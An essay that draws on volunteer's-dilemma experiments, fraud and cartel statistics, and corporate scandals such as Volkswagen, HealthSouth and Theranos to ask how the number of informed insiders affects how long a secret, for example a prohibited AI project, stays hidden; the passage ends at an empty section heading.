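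Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested whether people in larger groups volunteer less often and whether larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all. Their subjects played 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. In each round, everyone received a dollar if at least one person volunteered and 20 cents if nobody did, and volunteering cost 20 cents. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers is 6 per cent for pairs and 22 per cent for groups of twelve. Individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer.

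Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding random error to the equilibrium. Players usually choose the better option, but a large group needs only one person to volunteer when it isn't the better option. *Application*, a worked example that re-estimates the model from the same data, estimates that individuals volunteer 67 per cent of the time in pairs and 20 per cent in groups of twelve. At those rates, nobody would volunteer in about 11 per cent of pairs and 7 per cent of groups of twelve.

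Kopányi-Peuker ran the test with much larger groups. Her 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. A volunteer brought everyone in the group 10 euros and paid either 5 or 8 euros. At 5 euros, 31 per cent of subjects volunteered in groups of three, 20 per cent in groups of fifteen, 23 per cent in the group of 39 and 21 per cent in the group of 103. At 8 euros, the rates were 20, 11, 23 and 18 per cent.

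After the initial fall, the rate of volunteering stopped declining. Groups of three had a volunteer 67 per cent of the time when volunteering cost 5 euros and 41 per cent when it cost 8 euros. All sixteen of the larger groups had one, although the equilibrium predicts that about half of them would fail at 5 euros and four-fifths at 8 euros. In each of the two largest groups, about twenty people paid to volunteer when one would have been enough. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, so the evidence on whole groups of that size is limited, but the individual decisions support the same conclusion. An earlier experiment by Franzen (1995), with 203 subjects and groups of up to 101, also found more volunteering than the theory predicts and no steady decline with size.

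Group size may also affect how quickly someone acts. In *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect*, Campos-Mercade let subjects choose when to help. People on their own helped immediately, while members of larger groups helped later or not at all. But the person in need got help sooner and more often from larger groups. His explanation is that some bystanders are altruistic and others selfish, so a larger group is more likely to include someone who does not wait.

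These results count against the prediction that a larger group is more likely to stay silent, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would report a real secret. Students who volunteered lost a few euros or less, while an insider may lose a career or go to prison. Kopányi-Peuker's subjects knew exactly how many others were in the group and that one volunteer would be enough. Insiders may not know who else has understood the secret, and one leak may fail because nobody believes it. Experimenters assign people to groups at random, whereas an organization with something to hide can choose people it expects to stay quiet.

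### Insiders with different costs and motives

Diekmann's result also depends on treating all insiders as alike. Some have much less to lose than others, for example because they have already resigned or have a job waiting abroad. In an equilibrium where everyone leaves the decision to chance, the theory oddly predicts that insiders with more to lose report more often than those with less to lose, because each person's probability of reporting has to keep the others indifferent between reporting and staying silent. Diekmann illustrated this in 1993 with three bystanders at a drowning, only one of whom can swim. In the equilibrium, the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can.

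People behave more sensibly than this. *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) reports an experiment in which 144 students played 24 rounds in groups of two or six. The rewards were the same as in the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, but each player's cost was either 20 or 60 cents. Low-cost players volunteered 62 per cent of the time and high-cost players 22 per cent. In pairs, low-cost players who knew their partner's cost volunteered 92 per cent of the time if it was high but 51 per cent if it was low. In groups of six where players knew each other's costs, low-cost players volunteered 53 per cent of the time if at least one other member had a high cost and 26 per cent if all costs were low.

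People wait when they think a colleague is as well placed to act, but the person with the least to lose tends to come forward. Larger groups are more likely to include someone with very little to lose. Suppose that one insider in twenty has almost nothing to lose, or would report on principle whatever the others did. A group of ten then has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and a group of fifty has a 92 per cent chance. The independence assumption is reasonable for these people, and headcount matters roughly as it does in the constant-rate model.

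Whether extra insiders help or hinder exposure therefore depends on how most of them would behave alone. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, combined a laboratory experiment with data from field experiments on bystanders. One person is more likely than a group to produce the moral outcome if most people would do the right thing alone, and less likely if most would not. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people would report a secret if they alone knew it, but only 10 per cent would as members of a group of ten. The group would expose the secret 65 per cent of the time, less often than the single insider. If instead only 10 per cent would report alone and 5 per cent in the group, the group would expose it 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the single insider.

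An organization that selects its staff for loyalty probably resembles the second case. Each additional person then raises the risk of exposure, even if having colleagues makes everyone more hesitant to talk.

The closest experimental match to whistleblowing is an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share a pot of money and others can reject the offer. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which only the proposer and some of the responders, the insiders, knew the size of the pot. If the pot was small, an honest offer could look unfair to the other responders, the outsiders, so insiders had a financial reason to reveal the pot's size before the outsiders rejected the offer. If the pot was large, insiders gained nothing by revealing its size and could only have done so for the outsiders' sake.

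In *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, an earlier version of this work, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) report that insiders who stood to gain did not leave whistleblowing to others, even though they would have earned more by doing so. When the only motive was altruism, the presence of other insiders sharply reduced whistleblowing. Grimm and colleagues conclude that a whistleblowing policy should make sure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group, and need not worry about insiders relying on one another.

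Wanting to protect the public is thus different from feeling obliged to report regardless of what others do. The desire to protect the public seems to weaken when others could act, and it is the more likely motive when the danger falls mainly on outsiders, as with a prohibited AI project. The finding that self-interested insiders do not wait for others is harder to generalize, because people with money at stake volunteered less in larger groups in experiments by Goeree and colleagues and by Healy and Pate.

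The personal burden of coming forward can also depend on how many people do it. Two engineers with matching accounts are harder to dismiss or punish than one. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a burden that falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If the initial burden is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to act, even though each member has less incentive to do so.

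Waiting for a colleague to report does not make an insider less likely to leak the secret by accident. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, in addition to the chance of reporting in Diekmann's equilibrium when the cost of reporting is half the benefit. The secret's chance of surviving is then about 25 per cent with two insiders, 42 per cent with ten, 30 per cent with fifty and 18 per cent with a hundred. If insiders counted on a colleague's slip, they would report less, and the decline would begin at a larger group size. Once the group is big enough, however, accidents alone mean that each new member lowers the secret's chance of surviving.

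### Leniency, rewards and payments for silence

An authority can change insiders' incentives by treating the first person to report differently from everyone else. Antitrust authorities in the United States and the European Union, for example, offer full immunity only to the first cartel member to confess. A guilty insider who waits until someone else reports then faces punishment, whereas in Diekmann's game an insider who waits still benefits from the other person's report.

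An insider who took part in a crime might face five years in prison if someone else confessed first, but no punishment if nobody confessed. If the legal fees and lost income from confessing would be as bad for them as one year in prison, confessing is the better choice when the chance that someone else will do so exceeds one in five. If each colleague has a 2 per cent chance of confessing over the coming year, an insider with nine colleagues faces a 17 per cent risk that at least one will confess, and does better to stay silent. With forty-nine colleagues, the risk is 63 per cent. Confessing becomes the better choice at a group size of about thirteen.

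An insider who works this out will realize that the others can too, and will expect them to confess more often than 2 per cent of the time. That gives the insider a stronger reason to confess first, which in turn gives everyone else a stronger reason to do the same. Expecting others to talk is therefore a reason to hurry, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma it is a reason to stay silent. Each additional insider adds to the pressure to confess first.

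The race to confess depends on leniency being limited. If the authority gave immunity to everyone who eventually confessed, insiders could wait for someone else to begin. Leniency also gives no incentive to people who face no legal risk, such as a technician who learned only later what the project was. A cash reward for the first report can make them race too, because anyone who reports later gets nothing. Both offers work only if insiders believe that the authority will keep its promise and that their evidence is good enough to qualify.

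Punishment without leniency may discourage reporting. If a ban makes every participant a criminal, those who report the project also incriminate themselves. The penalty meant to deter them from joining then becomes part of *c*, what they lose by reporting.

An organization may try to outbid the authority by paying insiders to stay silent. Suppose an insider who reported would receive a $300,000 reward and suffer losses worth $100,000. The organization would have to pay that insider at least $200,000 to stay silent. It has to offer this to every informed insider separately, because any one of them could collect the whole reward while the others remain silent. The total is at least $1 million for five insiders and $10 million for fifty, while the authority pays its $300,000 only once. With fifty insiders, raising the reward by $100,000 would cost the authority another $100,000 and the organization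 another $5 million.

Turnover also raises the bill, because the organization has to pay former staff too. An insider can take the money and report anyway, or demand more, and the payments may attract an auditor's attention. High salaries can partly serve the same purpose less conspicuously if staff expect to lose them when the project ends. This calculation is based on insiders responding only to money, and it matters less for people who are loyal to the organization or believe in what it is doing.

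### How often people pass on other people's secrets

Loyalty and moral disapproval hardly arise when strangers play for small sums. Salerno and Slepian (2022) examined both in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, which reports nine studies with American and other online participants. In one, participants imagined that a friend had asked them to keep a secret. If the secret involved something they considered morally wrong, 34 per cent said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14 per cent if it did not.

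Salerno and Slepian also asked about real secrets, since people may not act as they say they would in a hypothetical case. They gave 150 people a list of 20 kinds of behaviour, from theft and infidelity to planning a surprise, and asked which ones they knew someone had secretly engaged in. The participants had learned of 2,064 such secrets and had revealed 620 (30 per cent). The odds of revealing a secret rose by about 9 per cent with each additional point on a ten-point scale of how wrong they considered the behaviour. People who were more outraged by a behaviour were more likely to see exposure as a fitting punishment, and those who saw it that way were more likely to have revealed the secret.

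The pattern weakened when the secret's owner had confided it directly. Another 152 participants reported 1,843 confided secrets and had revealed 475 of them (26 per cent). Overall, they were no more likely to reveal the secrets they considered more immoral. Outrage still made people more likely to tell, but something else made them less likely to. Salerno and Slepian suspect it was a wish to protect the person who had trusted them.

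The list included some behaviour that an employer or regulator might care about. The following table shows how often participants passed it on.

| Secret behaviour | Revealed, however learned | Revealed, if confided |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 37% | 26% |
| Other illegal activity | 35% | 23% |
| Cheating at work or school | 28% | 18% |
| Unhappiness at work | 37% | 31% |

People told others about a colleague's or friend's unhappiness at work at least as often as they told others about theft, though hardly anyone considered the unhappiness wrong. Disapproval is therefore only one of several reasons for talking. Colleagues who share a secret project may also be more like confidants than bystanders, and their loyalty could then offset much of the outrage that a dangerous or illegal project might provoke.

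The figures are self-reported, and participants may have forgotten some disclosures or chosen not to admit them. They cover personal secrets, most of which involved no legal duty to keep quiet or threat of dismissal. They also don't give a yearly rate, because participants could have learned the secrets at any time in their lives.

The question was whether they had told anyone at all, so telling a spouse counted as much as telling the police. If fifty informed insiders each had an independent 26 per cent chance of telling someone, about thirteen would be expected to do so, and the chance that none did would be less than one in a million. The secret could still escape exposure, because those insiders might tell only people who kept it, such as their spouses.

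## What records of exposed frauds and cartels show

Experiments and surveys can show how willing people are to talk, but not how long a real secret lasts. Exposed frauds and cartels are a better guide to how long secrets last because they leave behind lawsuits, settlements and investigators' reports. These records show how long the wrongdoing went on much more reliably than how many people knew about it.

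### Frauds against an employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has collected such cases for thirty years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 usable accounts from 143 countries and territories. Each account covers the largest case an investigator completed between January 2024 and September 2025. All the cases involve people who cheated their own organization, for example by billing it for goods that never arrived.

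The median fraud lasted 12 months. A third came to light within six months, and 5 per cent lasted more than five years. If the chance of exposure were the same every month and the median were unchanged, about 29 per cent would have come to light within six months and 3 per cent would have lasted more than five years. The actual shares are both slightly higher, which would happen if some schemes were run carelessly and others carefully.

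Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, so their reports exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers and vendors supplied most of the other tips. Confessions exposed very few of the frauds. The risk to these secrets seems to have come mainly from people nearby who noticed something, and much less from those who had agreed to keep them.

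ACFE also breaks the cases down by the number of culprits and by the main culprit's rank.

| Culprits | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

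The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one culprit, two, or three or more. Given the 12-month median for one culprit, the constant-rate model would predict 6 months for two and at most 4 for three or more, if each culprit were equally likely to give the fraud away and nothing else mattered.

This is weak evidence that numbers don't matter, because the table counts culprits, not everyone who knew. A lone bookkeeper may have more suspicious colleagues than three executives who work closely together. Culprits who collude can also get around controls that would stop one person, such as requiring one employee to request a payment and another to approve it. Rank could hide an effect of numbers too, if larger groups more often include senior people, whose frauds last longer. Many of the medians in ACFE's report are exactly 12 months, which suggests that investigators often rounded to a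 whole year.

In these cases the employer was the victim and usually wanted to know. Whistleblowers who did not use formal reporting channels most often told their direct supervisor (32 per cent). Such a report may not expose a secret that the organization's leaders are keeping.

### Frauds by large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds, usually by the company's own management, at companies with assets of more than $750 million. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004, then removed small and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and several other kinds of case. The frauds are "alleged" because companies settle such suits before a verdict.

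For each case they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who had started the exposure. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. At the energy company Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually named, because the scandal was already coming out when she supplied details.

They excluded the frauds that the companies' own governance had exposed, which left 152. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, industry regulators and the media 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, exposed 7 per cent.

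Employees exposed about 12 per cent of all 216 frauds, half their share in ACFE's cases. The true figure may be higher, since a journalist who seemed to uncover a fraud alone may have had a secret source inside the company. The two samples also differ in many ways, but the gap is what one would expect if reporting is harder when it means accusing one's own management. A company hiding a prohibited project would resemble the 216 frauds more than ACFE's cases.

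Among employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name.

Employees seem to have been much more likely to expose fraud when they could be paid for it. Under a US law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Such claims are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there and 14 per cent in all other industries, and the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of the industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress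 gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. If the comparison between industries is sound, the same number of insiders can be about three times as likely to expose a secret when they stand to gain enough.

Companies can also give their staff a reason to stay silent. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. They found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while misreporting their finances. Misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

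Suppose an employee holds options to buy 1,000 shares at $20 each when the market price is $24. Exercising them would bring a profit of $4,000. In the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, the share price fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around exposure. A fall of that size would take this price to $19.20 and wipe out the profit. The pattern is only a correlation, and fast-growing companies may be more inclined both to grant options and to misreport. Still, it suggests that a company can lower the leak rate of its whole workforce, including employees whose suspicions it doesn't know about.

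### The share that stays hidden

Lawsuits and investigations cover only the wrongdoing that somebody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited Enron and about a fifth of large publicly traded US companies. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look hard for old problems, and journalists and short sellers were searching for the next Enron.

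The share of companies with an exposed fraud is the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. The method assumes that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere before the collapse, so the ratio between the two groups' exposed shares equals the ratio between their chances of detection. It also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, which makes their chance of detection one. The normal chance of detection is then the exposed share elsewhere divided by the exposed share among Andersen's former clients.

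Suppose 30 frauds come out among 1,000 former Andersen clients and 10 among 1,000 other companies. If every fraud in the first group came out, and fraud was equally common in both groups, the second group also had 30 frauds. One in three of those was detected, and the other 20 stayed hidden.

Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have been reacting to the new scrutiny. The estimated chance of detection was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed, 34 per cent for corrected financial statements (excluding clerical errors), 47 per cent for all kinds of securities fraud, and 52 per cent for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. Dyck and colleagues consider the first two estimates the most reliable because the new auditors had the most influence on those kinds of detection. Their best estimate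 of the chance of detection is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45. On that basis, about 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients, which included Enron, were no worse than other companies. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, they did not do significantly worse. If they were worse in ways that these measures missed, the method would overstate the hidden share.

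The assumption of complete detection is harder to believe. Another study estimates that about a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved with the account to a new firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the clients' frauds, the normal chance of detection would be about 27 per cent instead of 33. Other companies also came under closer examination after Enron, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Both problems make the estimate of normal detection too high, so Dyck and colleagues regard it as an upper bound.

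Researchers who estimate the yearly hazard of exposure from how long exposed frauds lasted can also overestimate it if they ignore hidden cases. Suppose that frauds end at a constant rate, some through exposure and others quietly, and that exposed frauds lasted three years on average. A researcher who saw only the exposed frauds would estimate the hazard of exposure at about 33 per cent a year. But if only a third of all frauds end in exposure, the hazard of exposure is about 11 per cent and the hazard of a quiet end is about 22 per cent. If employees start 12 per cent of exposures, as in the earlier study, the entire workforce contributes only about 1.3 per cent a year. The correction is large enough to matter, even though the three-year average is invented and a fraud can be exposed after it ends.

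### Cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. As in a prohibited project, the organizations themselves are breaking the rules and an authority is looking for them.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated a cartel's yearly risk of getting caught from 184 price-fixing cases that US authorities brought between 1961 and 1988. Their model assumed that cartels start and end at random but at steady rates, so the yearly risk of ending can be calculated from the average lifetime. If cartels last seven years on average, about one in seven, or 14 per cent, will end each year. Bryant and Eckard put the risk of getting caught at no more than 13 to 17 per cent a year.

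This estimate is a maximum because the sample includes only cartels that were caught. If the authorities catch 14 a year out of 100 active cartels that they will eventually find, and there are another 100 that they will never find, the yearly risk for a cartel chosen at random is only 7 per cent. The cases are also old. The United States strengthened its offer of immunity to cartel members in 1993, so the risk today may be different.

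Many cartels also break up before anyone finds them, because a member cheats or a new competitor undercuts them. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a study of how long international cartels lasted, therefore treats collapse from within and discovery by an authority as competing risks. If 10 of 100 cartels break up in a year and the authorities catch another 5, for instance, the hazard of exposure is about 5 per cent, not 15. The study found that the risk of a cartel ending from any cause rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up their efforts against international cartels. Enforcement can thus change a hazard even when the number of people who know stays the same.

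Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, tried to estimate the number of undetected cartels with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. To count fish, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in that batch, the larger the population must be.

With cartels, a first conviction serves as the mark. Suppose an authority catches 50 firms in one period and 40 in the next, and 8 of the 40 are repeat offenders. If all 50 kept colluding after their first conviction, the authority caught 16 per cent of them again. If it caught other colluding firms at the same rate, the 40 firms came from a population of about 250. Ormosi used a more flexible version that lets the chance of discovery vary, and concluded that the authorities discover fewer than a fifth of the firms in cartels.

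The method overestimates the hidden population if convicted firms stop colluding or hide it better, because few will be convicted again. It underestimates that population if the authority watches convicted firms more closely than others.

Cartel studies usually measure size by the number of member firms, which is a poor substitute for the number of informed insiders. A three-firm cartel may involve forty sales managers who know that prices are fixed, far more insiders than a ten-firm cartel run by ten executives who meet in private. Adding a firm also makes it harder to agree on prices and easier to cheat, so a link between the number of firms and how long a cartel lasts could have nothing to do with leaks.

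### When someone new finds out

Case studies of individual whistleblowers show in more detail what insiders do after they learn a secret. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases range from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports.

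At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, but a sample of whistleblowers was likely to show this, so the figure does not show how often secrets come out in other ways. At least 90 per cent understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, while only 20 to 33 per cent had taken part in it. As in Grimes's three scandals, a count of participants would have missed most of the people who exposed the secret.

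Wrongdoing was ongoing in 80 per cent of the cases. In the 19 of these with a known end date, it lasted a median of 3 years and a mean of about 7. Without two cases that lasted 26 and 38 years, the mean would be about 4. At least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but that report was often not enough. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, while at least 83 per cent of the final ones went outside it.

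If wrongdoing typically lasts three years and whistleblowers typically report within one, a secret may be most at risk soon after someone new learns it. Staff turnover would then matter as well as headcount, because each replacement who learns the secret would start another year of higher risk.

The timing alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose people learn of a three-year fraud at random times and are equally likely to report it in any month after that. Those who find out late have little time left to wait. Among those who report before the fraud ends, 56 per cent would do so within a year of finding out, even though their willingness to report never changed. Beri and Baker's figure of 67 per cent counts cases with missing information as if the report had come after more than a year. Among the 25 cases where they know the delay, the figure is about 80 per cent, which is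 higher than 56 per cent, but the sample is small.

Long-running cases would provide a better test. In a seven-year fraud, only about 27 per cent of reports would come within a year of discovery if willingness to report stayed constant, but Beri and Baker's averages do not show how quickly whistleblowers reported in the longest cases. The date of discovery may also be uncertain, since people often suspect something long before they are sure.

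A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded. If 99 of every 100 people who learned of such wrongdoing stayed silent, these thirty cases would look the same. They indicate when whistleblowers tend to speak, but not how likely a new insider is to become one.

The fraud studies give the turnover argument some independent support. Dyck and colleagues note that most frauds disclosed by the companies themselves coincided with a change of managers or a crisis that forced a restructuring. New managers have less reason to protect a fraud they did not start, and may prefer to blame it on their predecessors. But a failing fraud can also cause the crisis that brings in new managers, so the change of managers may not be what exposed it.

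ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 8 months in organizations that rotated jobs or made employees take holidays, and 12 months in those that did neither. Under both policies, someone else handles the culprit's records. Frauds by people who refused to take holidays lasted a median of at least 18 months. However, organizations that rotate jobs probably have other controls too, and several of these were associated with even larger differences. For example, the median was 8 months with surprise audits and 16 without. Having a second person check the books may therefore matter more than having someone new do it.

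At least 77 per cent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers reported wrongdoing while they still worked for the employer, even though people who have left have less to fear from it. This suggests that the main risk comes from people joining rather than leaving, although nobody knows how many former employees knew of the wrongdoing and kept quiet.

If people are more likely to expose a secret in their first year of knowing it, turnover could greatly increase the risk of exposure. Suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret in the first year after learning it, and a 0.1 per cent chance in each later year. If fifty people all learn it at the start, the chance of exposure is 39 per cent in the first year, but only about 5 per cent in each year after that. Suppose instead that, from the second year on, ten of the fifty leave each year and ten newcomers replace them. The yearly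 risk is then about 14 per cent in the second year and rises slowly, because the growing number of former staff still know the secret. Over five years, the chance of exposure is 50 per cent for the stable team and 69 per cent for the changing one. Keeping the same team would help little in a project that lasts only a year, because everyone would be new to the secret.

### The missing headcount

None of these datasets isolates the effect of the number of people who knew. Beri and Baker recorded the size of each organization, with a median of about 38,000 employees, but most of those employees presumably did not know about the wrongdoing. ACFE's breakdown by number of culprits comes closest, but its flat result could be due to rank, collusion or rounding as easily as to any effect of the number of insiders on secrecy.

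Measuring the effect of headcount would require comparable secrets with different numbers of informed insiders, a record of when each person found out, and a way to include secrets that were never exposed. For exposed cases, investigators could reconstruct how many people knew, and when they found out, by asking those involved. Without such data, a statistical link between headcount and exposure in real organizations remains unproven, and the value of *p* for a small, fully informed team remains a matter of judgement.

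## Corporate schemes that lasted years

Court records and official inquiries can partly supply the missing headcounts. They never list everyone who knew, but they identify some people who certainly did and often describe what those people did about it. The records are detailed enough to compare six companies: the German carmaker Volkswagen, the American health-care company HealthSouth, the engineering group Siemens, the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, Bernard Madoff's investment firm and the blood-testing company Theranos.

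| Case | Years hidden | Documented informed insiders | Total staff | Who exposed it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen: rigged emissions tests | 9 (2006–2015) | 6–40 | About 600,000 | University researchers tested cars on the road, and an employee later told regulators the reason for the results |
| HealthSouth: invented profits | 7 (1996–2003) | 5–16 | 51,000 | A finance chief who had taken part reported it |
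| Siemens: bribes to foreign officials | Nearly 8 (1999–2006) | No count, probably hundreds | About 428,000 | Prosecutors raided its offices |
| Daihatsu: falsified safety tests | 34 (1989–2023) | No count | About 12,000 | A whistleblower reported one irregularity, and investigators found the rest |
| Madoff: fake investment fund | At least 16 (to 2008) | 2–15 | Under 200 | Madoff confessed to his sons as the money ran out, and they told the authorities |
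| Theranos: unreliable blood tests | 2 (2013–2015) | At least 5 | About 800 | Laboratory staff went to a journalist and to regulators |

The documented insiders are mostly people who were charged or convicted, so the true numbers are probably higher. Madoff's case is the exception, because only he and his deputy clearly admitted knowing that the fund made no trades, and some of the other thirteen people convicted denied knowing.

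### Outside testing at Volkswagen

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, but its engineers could not design an engine that appealed to buyers and met the strict 2007 limit on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. In a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that the engineers had instead built a "defeat device", software that recognized the fixed driving pattern of the official laboratory test and switched the car to a cleaner mode during it. On the road, emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 of these cars in the country.

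Volkswagen accepted in the agreement that six supervisors had known, along with engineers at the company, its subsidiary Audi and a supplier it half owned, but it named no one. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced charges against six executives and employees. About 40 people deleted thousands of documents in 2015, after a company lawyer made remarks that several of them took as a hint to do so. Far more than 40 people may have known. According to Carrier Management (2016), the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* learned from the company's internal investigation that many managers and staff who dealt with emissions had known about the software, and that their department had discussed it openly as early as 2006.

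These people did object inside the company. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software they were borrowing from Audi was pure test-cheating and that they could not use it in the American cars as it stood. That autumn, engineers objected to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007 ended much the same way. In July 2012 engineers told two other supervisors that the software was probably damaging the cars' exhaust systems. Both supervisors ordered them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Some employees objected again when colleagues proposed an improved version that also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, but a supervisor approved it in April 2013.

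Nearly all of these objections went to superiors who were responsible for the engines. In 2011, one engineer who had taken part in the deception went instead to a senior manager outside the department, but Carrier Management reports that the manager did not react. No one seems to have gone to a regulator. According to Auto Remarketing's *3 states file lawsuit against VW over ‘Dieselgate’*, state attorneys general who investigated the company found no evidence that any employee had blown the whistle.

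Researchers at West Virginia University, who had no inside information, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two of them, both Volkswagens, had emissions up to about 40 times the legal limit. The results reached Volkswagen in March 2014, and for the next 17 months its staff gave regulators false explanations and offered repairs that did not address the cause. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory. Two weeks later, the company admitted that it had used a defeat device.

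The researchers made the exposure possible, but an insider ended the stalemate. Regulators were already threatening to refuse approval for the 2016 models, so the truth would probably have come out anyway, though perhaps much later. Audi continued to hide a similar device in its larger engines until November. An authority with technical evidence therefore doesn't have to wait for a volunteer, because it can question many insiders repeatedly and needs only one of them to stop lying.

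### Insiders who reported

The HealthSouth fraud required much less technical skill. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2003), all five men who had been the company's finance chief since the 1980s said in court filings that, shortly before each quarterly announcement, they told the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, what the company had really earned, and he picked a higher figure that matched Wall Street's expectations. The accountants then had to make the books agree. Scrushy's lawyers said he knew nothing of the fraud. A jury acquitted him of all 36 charges in 2005 (Kwon, 2009, *Birmingham's Biggest Crooks*), but courts found 16 other HealthSouth officials guilty of fraud, conspiracy and other crimes.

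CFO, a magazine for finance executives, dates the fraud from 1996 to 2002. Aaron Beam, the first of the five finance chiefs, left in September 1997 and did not expose it in the next five and a half years. If people are most likely to report a secret soon after learning it, each of his four successors should have put the fraud at risk. But a company can promote people who already know, or who have shown that they will go along, so turnover at the top may add less risk than ordinary turnover.

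Weston Smith, one of those successors, finally went to the authorities. Another, Bill Owens, then secretly recorded a conversation with Scrushy for the FBI on 18 March 2003, just before agents raided the headquarters. Owens mentioned in it that his wife was worried about what would happen to him. A US law in force since the previous summer required finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally and made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison. This may have made staying silent look more dangerous than confessing.

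At Theranos, the people who talked were much more junior. The Californian company claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, and began testing the public in pharmacies in September 2013. Its own device was unreliable and could handle only a few of the tests, so the laboratory ran most on other manufacturers' machines. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two recent graduates, saw failed quality checks, complained internally, and left in 2014. Shultz wrote to a New York state regulator under a false name, and Cheung later wrote to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. They and a former laboratory director also spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article in October 2015. Juries convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud in 2022.

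In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Toyota's subsidiary Daihatsu admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests. This first admission concerned 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. An independent committee then examined Daihatsu's other tests and found new irregularities in 174 items across 25 test categories, affecting 64 models, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that the earliest irregularity dated from 1989 and that the number grew from 2014.

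The whistleblower did not need to know all this, because a report about one kind of test led investigators to many others. The irregularities may also have been a long series of small secrets, each known to a few people in one test team, rather than one secret that Daihatsu kept for 34 years. The long silence would then be less impressive, since someone who falsified a test in 1989 need not have known about the tests of 2014.

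### Warnings that did not stop Siemens or Madoff

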